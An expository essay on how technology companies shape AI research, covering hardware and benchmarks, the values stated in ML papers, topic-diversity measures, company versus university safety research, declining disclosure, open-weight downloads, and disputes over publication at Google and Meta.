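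Software can also influence what researchers study. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules. These languages made it easy to program symbolic AI, in which people write the rules a machine follows, but not neural networks. Many researchers now rely on Meta's PyTorch, so ideas that it handles well are easier to try.

The early lottery is weak evidence that companies steer research, since chip makers had not designed GPUs with AI in mind. Hooker's argument applies more directly to firms now that they design chips for the models they already use. In 2020, Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. A chip must stay in use for more than three years to pay for itself, so designers favour methods with proven customers. One method that fits badly is the capsule network, designed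 to recognise objects from different angles, which runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion models, a possible alternative to transformers that lacks efficient hardware.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on other machines. Capsule networks may simply be worse. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for them. But a company that makes its own chips can do this far more easily than a university group.

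Benchmarks also influence the research agenda. When reviewers reward high scores, researchers work on whatever raises them, and *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes how this draws later work in the same direction. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues more generally that types of model, such as deep learning or support vector machines, organise researchers' work, and that social values affect the field's shifts between them. If large models do best on the accepted tests, organisations with a lot of compute have an advantage in deciding what counts as progress.

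Companies can also steer a field by releasing models that others then study, as Google did with BERT, or by treating a problem as important before others do. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) examined almost 11,000 papers from five years of NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML. On average, industry published on trending topics two years before academia. This could be because academics followed companies, or because companies noticed sooner where the field was going.

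### The values that papers state

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined what researchers present as good about their work. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They defined a "value" as any property presented as desirable in machine learning research. The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, added values as they found them, and checked every sentence against the final list of 75.

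Two people independently labelled 40 per cent of the papers, and their labels for individual values matched 87 per cent of the time. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people would often agree by chance. Kappa, which allows for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.45 for the values in each paper. Birhane and colleagues call this moderate. Agreement was better on whether a paper discussed possible harms (0.79) and on which values were the most common overall.

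Performance appeared most often, in 96 per cent of the 100 papers, followed by generalisation at 89 per cent and efficiency at 84 per cent. (An earlier version of the study, which some later work cites, put performance at 87 per cent.) None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no social need for the research, and only two papers mentioned that it might do harm.

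Birhane and colleagues argue that such values sound neutral but favour organisations that are already powerful. Their best example is efficiency. Only 15 per cent of the papers that praised efficiency valued it in the sense of needing few resources. Authors more often meant that a method could handle larger models or more data on the same machines, which helps organisations with the most machines. The general argument depends more on interpretation, since a hospital with little money also benefits from an accurate model.

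Over the same decade, the share of these papers with a company author rose from 24 to 55 per cent, and the share with any tie to a company, including funding, reached 79 per cent. Machine learning researchers evidently prized performance before large technology firms became so prominent. All but four of the 100 papers treated performance as a value, so nearly all of those from 2008 and 2009 did, when fewer than a quarter had a company author. Companies may have reinforced this preference, but Birhane and colleagues did not compare papers with and without company ties, which would be needed to show it.

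A larger sample would make such a comparison easier. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to find values in abstracts, but leaves the link between those values and funding to future work. Birhane and colleagues doubt that software can replace human readers. The software they tried labelled papers poorly and favoured values that are easy to spot.

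### How to read a diversity index

Measuring whether a field has narrowed requires a single number for how its papers are distributed. One common choice is the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. With *n* topics sorted from smallest to largest and *x*ᵢ papers on topic *i*,

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) ÷ (n × all papers) − (n + 1) ÷ n

The index is 0 if every topic has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if one topic has nearly all of them. For a field with 100 papers on four topics, divided 10, 20, 30 and 40, the sum in brackets is 10 + 40 + 90 + 160 = 300, so G = 600 ÷ 400 − 5 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

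The Herfindahl index is simpler. It is the sum of the squared topic shares, so it also rises with concentration. For the same field it is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30.

| Papers on each topic (invented) | Gini | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 8, 17, 26, 49 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Between the second and third rows, the largest topic grows from 40 to 49 per cent of the field, and both indices rise. In the last row, someone writes one paper on a new topic and nobody abandons an old one. The Gini index jumps to 0.39 because the new topic is much smaller than the others, while the Herfindahl index falls slightly. A rising Gini index can therefore mean that researchers are crowding into popular topics or that they are starting new ones.

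Unlike those two indexes, the Rao-Stirling index accounts for how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Suppose half of a field's papers are on one topic and half on another. If the topics are close, at a distance of 0.2, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If they are far apart, at 0.9, it is 0.225. The Weitzman index uses only the distances, not the shares, so a few people working on unusual topics can keep it high even when almost everyone else works on the same topic.

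### The range of topics up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, feared that AI might settle on deep learning too early, much as carmakers settled on the combustion engine over steam and electric power. A field without alternatives has nothing to switch to if its dominant method proves seriously flawed, and it has fewer ideas to combine. AlphaGo, for example, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with older tree-search techniques. Individual researchers have little reason to keep a less popular method alive, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

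Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. Their AI set consisted of the roughly 89,000 papers in four AI categories, plus papers in other categories that used AI terms unusually often. Their topic model produced 750 topics, and they discarded 193 that were mostly sets of stock academic words. They treated two topics as close if the same papers often contained both.

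The diversity indices that take account of topic shares rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while the Weitzman index rose earlier and more smoothly. Deep learning seems to have broadened AI research at first, as people tried it on new problems. The general pattern held with a different way of selecting AI papers, a different topic model and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year, though some of these versions showed a decline at the end. The data end before ChatGPT, so they do not cover the period when large language models became dominant.

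Klinger and colleagues compared company research with other research by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. They used samples of equal size because a larger collection covers more topics. Company papers were less diverse on every index. They concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the use of GPUs, while academics did more on medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers considered social impact no less than academic ones did. The two results are compatible, since a paper on computer vision can discuss its social effects without being mainly about them.

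The difference is less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was less diverse on eight of nine versions of the indices, but the gap was clearly larger than chance on only two. The organisations with the least diverse research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are right, the divide may be between the leading laboratories and everyone else, with companies and universities in both groups.

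Papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the rest. Firms might gain citations simply by working on popular topics, so Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. This reduced the advantage only from a factor of about 2.5 to about 2.1. If citations reflect influence, companies with narrow interests influence a much larger field.

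### Attention across computer science up to 2025

Lu and colleagues, who dated the concentration of attention in computer science to 2017, measured it with the Gini index. For each of their 7.2 million papers, they took the ten words in the abstract with the highest TF-IDF scores, the measure Ahmed and Wahed used to compare firms' abstracts with those of universities. They counted how many papers each word represented in a given year. The index stayed near 0.26 from 1990 to 2017, through the rise of the web and the first years of deep learning, and reached 0.33 by 2025. In the invented field above, an increase of about this size corresponded to the largest topic growing from 40 to 49 per cent, but the comparison is rough because real vocabularies are far larger.

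The calculation leaves out words with no papers in a given year, so new, rare words can raise the index, a weakness listed in the table's last row. The figure also covers all of computer science. AI's share of the papers grew from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent after 2017, which alone could raise the index even if AI research remained as varied as before.

Lu and colleagues also tracked how ideas appear and disappear, treating each noun as an idea. They counted a noun as established once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. New ideas became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then rarer. The number of ideas in use levelled off after each breakthrough and then fell below the expected ceiling, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. They conclude that bigger breakthroughs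 use up the variety of ideas from which the next one must come.

New nouns are a crude measure of new ideas. The name of a new model counts as a new idea even if the model differs little from the last one, while an old word with a new technical meaning does not count. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used phrases instead of single nouns. Using phrases helps with compound terms but not with old words in new senses.

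### Success or steering

Deep learning worked, so researchers would have moved towards it even if companies had stayed out of AI. Lu and colleagues did not measure company involvement, but they did look for a similar cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, where firms have less influence. New ideas in that field surged and then declined as cryo-electron microscopy matured in the 2010s. This technique for imaging frozen molecules came mainly from academic instrument builders. A smaller surge followed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Narrowing after a breakthrough therefore does not seem to require a corporate sponsor, although this is a single comparison and one author is affiliated with Google.

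Conference rules can also narrow a field. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about 20 papers a round while the rest submitted about two. The more closely reviewing duties followed submissions, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the five. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand, did not include companies in the simulation, and present the result as an illustration rather than a forecast.

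The study by Klinger and colleagues comes closest of the text studies to separating deep learning's success from company influence, because it compares company papers with others from the same years, but they call it descriptive. The universities that worked most with companies were prominent American ones, several of them among the narrowest in their range of topics, and firms may have chosen partners who already specialised in deep learning. A better test, of the kind Klinger and colleagues recommend, would follow universities before and after they began working with a company, or researchers before and after they moved to one, and check whether their topics changed more than those of similar universities or researchers that did not.

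The two explanations also overlap. The transformer, which marks the turning point in Lu and colleagues' data, came from Google. Its spread was a technical success and also an example of a company influencing a field. Academics may have adopted it simply because they judged it the best tool available.

### Safety research at companies and universities

A company's choice of research topics matters most when the research is about its own products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They found 9,439 papers by searching OpenAlex for terms such as "language model", and added papers from the websites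 of OpenAI and Anthropic because OpenAlex contained none from Anthropic. They then used keywords and an OpenAI language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a language model to assign each to one of eight categories.

Under fractional counting, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers received 119,845 citations and the universities' 78,858. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably larger, because the data omitted an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has some 13,000 citations, and OpenAI's total in the data is only 17,709.

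Most company safety research concerned alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing, usually before release. Universities were far more prominent in research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues see this as a sign that commercial interests, along with worry about existential risk, draw companies away from studying the harm their products do in use. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to eight risky areas and found them in only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers.

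Dividing their counts by each group's total shows where the two differ:

| Area | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
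| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Companies wrote proportionally less about medicine and misinformation but twice as much about accuracy, which customers notice. The two groups wrote almost equally little about persuasion and disclosure, where one might most expect a company to avoid awkward findings. The keyword lists are narrow, so a paper on medical advice would count only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "hospital" or "clinician".

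Universities may neglect some of these subjects because they lack the data to study them. Companies hold the records of what users ask, what models answer and what goes wrong, and outsiders see only fragments. If that is the reason, companies limit the academic agenda by keeping the data to themselves, without persuading anyone. Strauss and colleagues did not test this explanation or examine whether companies had changed what universities study.

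Whether companies study the wrong risks also depends on which risks one thinks are greatest. Strauss and colleagues consider existential risk speculative and research on it a distraction from present harm. Someone who expects AI systems themselves to become dangerous would think companies are right to emphasise alignment. This emphasis does not have to come from commercial motives, since academic centres at Berkeley and Oxford helped develop these concerns.

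### The public agenda

Companies also influence what people outside AI regard as progress. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians want solutions because they usually bring understanding, but a company can produce a solution without much understanding. Birhane and colleagues made a similar complaint about machine learning, where authors treat accuracy on a test as success in itself.

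There is a reasonable case for such benchmarks. The answer to an unsolved problem can't be in a model's training data, and a computer can check a formal proof, so a solution is unusually good evidence of ability. Mathematicians had also declared these problems important before companies took them up. But companies can change the order in which problems receive attention. A firm gains more publicity from a famous problem than from an obscure one whose solution might teach mathematicians more.

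There is little evidence on whose research reaches the press and policymakers. Färber and Tampakis used media-attention scores, which favoured companies only on average. These scores combine mentions in government reports with mentions in popular posts, and Giziński and colleagues cite doubts about whether they measure social impact at all. Giziński and colleagues also cite Abdalla and Abdalla's finding that 59 per cent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Officials who consult those journals will often read work by people with such ties, and officials who start with the most cited research on AI safety will mostly read work by the companies themselves. To find out whether this affects policy, researchers could take the studies that legislators and regulators cite and sort them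 by their authors' employers and funders.

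## Audits and reported cases: what firms publish, release and withhold

Other researchers can use or check a company's work only if the company releases it. In the 2010s the large technology firms released a great deal. Google made TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, free to use in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and released BERT a year later. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the developers of the strongest models have disclosed much less about how they build them, but other firms, many of them Chinese, still release their models for free.

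### Why companies published, and why many stopped

Open research helped companies recruit. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) describes how technology companies attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. According to Sifted, a European technology news site, DeepMind started on the premise that staff would only do research and would not have to make money. In 2022 DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most cited AI papers, more than Microsoft, Stanford or Berkeley. This record gave the company prestige and probably made it easier to hire more researchers.

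Companies also gained from outsiders' use of their work. Students who learned TensorFlow or PyTorch at university started their first jobs already knowing the companies' tools, and other users reported bugs and wrote extensions. Academics who studied BERT found weaknesses that Google could then try to fix.

Google helped a competitor by publishing the transformer. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design and turned them into ChatGPT, which competes with Google's own products. Google had patented parts of the design, but nobody paid Google for using it, as Mohamed Abdalla pointed out to 许悦 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a report in China Science Daily. In the same report, Nur Ahmed said that a drug company can publish a finding and still rely on a patent to protect it, whereas an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technique. One likely reason is that a drug company can buy a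 rival's pill and analyse it, but an AI company cannot see which training methods a rival uses in its data centres.

When language models were mainly a research subject, a company lost little if a rival used its published ideas. Once companies sold access to the models, a published paper could improve a competing product. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and compute, citing both competition and safety. By early 2024, according to Albergotti, leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the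 main exception, still publishing its research and releasing the weights of its Llama language models.

Secrecy also makes it harder to measure who influences whom. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) grouped the innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models by the company responsible for each. Outside researchers cannot do the same for models that developers no longer describe publicly.

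### Start-ups and the scientific literature

John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies research practices, drew attention in 2015 to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that later proved to be a fraud. In a preprint posted on bioRxiv in July 2026, he and his colleagues investigated whether AI start-ups had a similar gap. They examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025.

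More than half of these companies had never led a scientific paper. Ioannidis and colleagues counted a publication only if a company researcher was its first or corresponding author, which usually means that person did most of the work or took responsibility for it. They found 2,077 such publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. The top 5 per cent of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more of the counted papers.

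The authorship rule leaves out papers that a company's staff joined but did not lead. If a doctoral student does most of the work during an internship and her professor is the corresponding author, the paper may not count for the company, even if it supplied the computers and several co-authors. Joint papers made up most of the firms' gain in Ahmed and Wahed's study, so the rule could exclude many papers. Many of the 317 companies probably sell applications that use other firms' models and have no research to publish.

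Ioannidis and colleagues found that the unicorns produced only about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. Their sample leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are not private start-ups. Stanford HAI put the share for industry as a whole at 11.5 per cent for 2024. The results show that the newer companies have never taken up the older firms' habit of publishing, but not whether Google or Microsoft has given it up. Industry's falling share of the 100 most cited papers is consistent with either firm having stopped.

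The count also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which start-ups often prefer because peer review can take months or years. Avijit Ghosh, of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told 许悦 that it matters little whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog, as long as it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it. Ioannidis similarly asked how anyone can judge whether the companies' claims are true and reproducible without a scientific record.

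### Scoring companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to the test that Ghosh proposed. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many different tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they had disclosed each of 100 pieces of information about their main model. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Two people scored every item separately, agreed on 89.4 per cent, and settled the rest by discussion. The average score rose from 37 in the first edition in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

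Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 items and left only nine unchanged. They also made some items stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies also changed. The four new ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all had low scores. The published scores imply that the other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Fourteen companies filed reports on themselves in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and Wan and colleagues had to compile the other six reports from public sources. Filing a report tends to raise a company's score because the company can use it to disclose information for the first time, as companies did on an average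 of 16.6 items in 2024.

Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which the new items could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta lost 29, and the French developer Mistral lost 37. Mistral did not file a report in 2025, so its loss may be partly due to the method. Meta did file one, but its score still fell by about half.

Individual cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence than the average across companies. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the compute, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report on Llama 4, and Google released its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

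The table gives the percentage of available points that some of the companies earned on different topics.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 100 | 31 |
| Size, make-up and availability of the data | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Compute | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 100 | 38 |
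| Risks | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 32 |
| Rules on acceptable use | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 69 |

Companies disclosed the most about the rules their customers must follow and the least about what another researcher would need to repeat the work. Meta had released Llama 4's weights and did well on basic facts about the model, but it disclosed less about risks than OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their weights private.

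Only IBM released code that lets others train its model, and only IBM described its data in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of what their models can do. No company reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders have no good way to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

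IBM earned 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. Wan and colleagues interpret the wide range of scores as a sign that disclosure is mostly a matter of choice, since market conditions neither force nor prevent openness. This is only partly right, because a company that has spent far more than IBM on a model near the frontier gives up more by explaining how it built it. IBM put the total cost of its model, Granite 3 8B, at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The three highest scorers, IBM, the American firm Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may want more documentation than the public does.

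Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on Epoch AI's list without training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in number. Of the 95 models from 2025, 45 were available through an API, which lets people send requests to a model on the company's machines without seeing its weights. Epoch's criteria favour expensive commercial systems, so the share of all AI models released with code is probably higher.

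### Models that anyone can download

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing model weights, from June 2020 to August 2025. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without anyone using them, so the researchers counted at most one download per user per day. For their main trends, they also counted only downloads of models less than a year old.

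Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of model downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal. Longpre and colleagues find this decline even when they credit each adapted model to the developer of the original. The change began with Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator released in 2022, which thousands of people adapted to produce particular styles.

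| Who posted the downloaded models | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |

These figures measure who distributes models, which is different from who can create them. Many of the individual users post adapted or compressed versions of models that a company trained. Universities' share of downloads has stayed at about a tenth, so they have not picked up the share that companies lost.

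Concentration has also begun to rise again. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models received 14 per cent of downloads of recent models. Chinese developers as a whole received 17.1 per cent and American developers 15.8 per cent. As with the notable models, new companies have partly replaced the old ones. Longpre and colleagues suggest a cycle in which one new technology spreads power among many developers and the leaders of the next concentrate it again, but five years of data are too few to test this.

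Downloads have also shifted toward models whose developers disclose less about the training data. Up to 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads were of models whose training data were disclosed and available, compared with 39.8 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of downloads going to models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI model to come with detailed information about its training data. In 2025, for the first time, models that failed this requirement were downloaded more than models that met it.

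Model size limits who benefits from released models. The mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to more than 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful machines download very large models, while most people still use models smaller than Pythia-1B.

Closed models still dominate the overall market. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

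Some firms with closed models also release open ones. Google's open Gemma 4, for example, uses the same research and training infrastructure as its closed Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. Academics who want to study how a strong language model works therefore have far better material than in 2020, when many of the largest models were out of reach. But those who want to know why it works, or to train a variant of it, usually still lack the data and code, except with a few fully open models built outside the large firms.

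### Whether open weights make a commons

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that open AI models do not by themselves reduce the power of large companies. They accept that openness is useful because it lets people reuse and extend a model and, to some extent, inspect it. But the term "open" covers everything from a fully documented model to one released with little more than its weights. Even with the most open model, users still need processors, data and skilled workers to create a rival, and a few companies control much of the supply.

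They also argue that openness can strengthen a company's position. When researchers everywhere use PyTorch or TensorFlow, their work fits easily into Meta's or Google's systems. A firm that releases a model can get outside improvements for free and can present itself as a friend of competition when governments consider regulating it.

Meta described Llama 2 as open source but did not disclose its training data. The licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other companies' language models. Under these terms, Llama 2 is not a commons in Lessig's sense. In Hess and Ostrom's tradition a commons can have rules, but users usually had a say in making them in the communities they studied. Meta wrote the Llama licence alone and could change it for the next model, or stop releasing models.

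The download data only partly support this argument. Individual users and online communities do a great deal with models they did not train, so openness has spread participation further than Widder and colleagues' account might suggest. But these users depend on companies for the original models. Released weights can't be taken back, so each release adds permanently to the commons. Users do not control whether companies release new models, however, and old ones lose much of their value in a field where the best models change every few months.

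### Disputes inside Google and Meta

Audits compare many companies but show little about how a company decides to withhold something. Insiders' accounts can show this, but not how common it is. People who leave in anger are more likely to talk to journalists than people whose papers pass review, and confidentiality agreements may keep other disputes from becoming public. Still, a single case can establish that a company has a certain power over its researchers and has used it.

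In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues and with academics including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper, published in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that large language models use a lot of energy, learn prejudice from poorly documented text, and produce fluent sentences that readers may mistake for understanding. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

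Gebru says Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that she had resigned. He also wrote that her team had submitted the paper one day before the conference deadline instead of the usual two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google had not enforced the two-week rule consistently. Thousands of employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting Gebru, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company.

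In both accounts, managers objected to the paper's content and told employees to take their names off it, which is the most important point for academic freedom. The paper still appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and became widely known, partly because some of its authors worked at universities and could publish regardless of Google's decision. If only Google staff had written it, people outside the company might never have learned of it.

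The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. A current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

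According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Suppressing the unfavourable comparison would be more serious than delaying a new technique, because it would bias the published record in Google's favour. A motive of favouring Google does not explain blocking criticism of a rival, which may have been an attempt to avoid a public quarrel. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Outsiders cannot check how many papers the rules have stopped, because no list of unpublished papers exists.

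The new rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its staff. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki on 20,900 people in research and engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 to 18.6 per cent. Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products.

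Publication rules probably matter to some researchers who leave, but their destinations suggest that money and a role in building the strongest models matter more. Anthropic, which holds back its findings on capabilities, took the largest share of those who left in the past year, 25 per cent, followed by Meta with 21 and OpenAI with 14. If freedom to publish were the main reason for leaving, more people would probably have gone to more open places. Staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares in companies about to go public.

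Meta, then called Facebook, set up its laboratory for fundamental AI research, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who made open publication one of its principles. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a new group that was building its most advanced models. Alexandr Wang, the head of the division, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. Meta did not present the cuts as a retreat from open science, and job cuts do not in themselves restrict publication. But they leave fewer people to publish, and they came in the same year that Meta's transparency score fell by half.

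Publishing in bulk can also cause problems. In October 2026 the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said that OpenAI's release of some 700 AI-generated mathematics papers had "annihilated" his field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). He warned that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. OpenAI had met Merton's standard by sharing its findings with everyone, but Duminil-Copin's complaint concerns the trained people who are also part of the commons. If young mathematicians see no problems left for them, fewer people may understand the theorems even as their number grows.

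### Reasons for withholding

Companies usually defend secrecy by citing competition, security or the risk of misuse. Each reason would justify withholding different information, so one can compare a company's stated reason with what it withholds.

Competition is the explanation that best fits the pattern. Companies say least about data and compute, which are expensive and which rivals would like to copy. Wan and colleagues note that developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. Competition can also explain some of the openness. A company that is behind may release weights to win users and developers it could not otherwise attract, and to make it harder for the leaders to charge high prices. Such a company still has reason to hide its methods, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only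 30 points on the index.

Legal risk is another reason firms withhold information. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A developer that lists its sources gives future claimants evidence. Reporting a model's risks could also expose the company to lawsuits from people the model later harms. These motives are understandable, but withholding the information protects the company from accountability rather than the public from danger.

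Security is a good reason to guard the weights of a powerful model against theft, and perhaps to keep some details of the defences private, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold information in general. Eight of the 13 companies on the index described how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both have cited security as a reason for not disclosing other things.

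Misuse is the strongest argument against releasing weights. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley whom Albergotti quotes, argues that malicious users could download an open model, disable its safety features and adapt it for their own purposes. A company can close an abusive customer's account but can't recall a model that people have already copied. OpenAI used this argument in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was harmless by today's standards, so the case is weak evidence about current models, which can do far more in fields such as cybersecurity.

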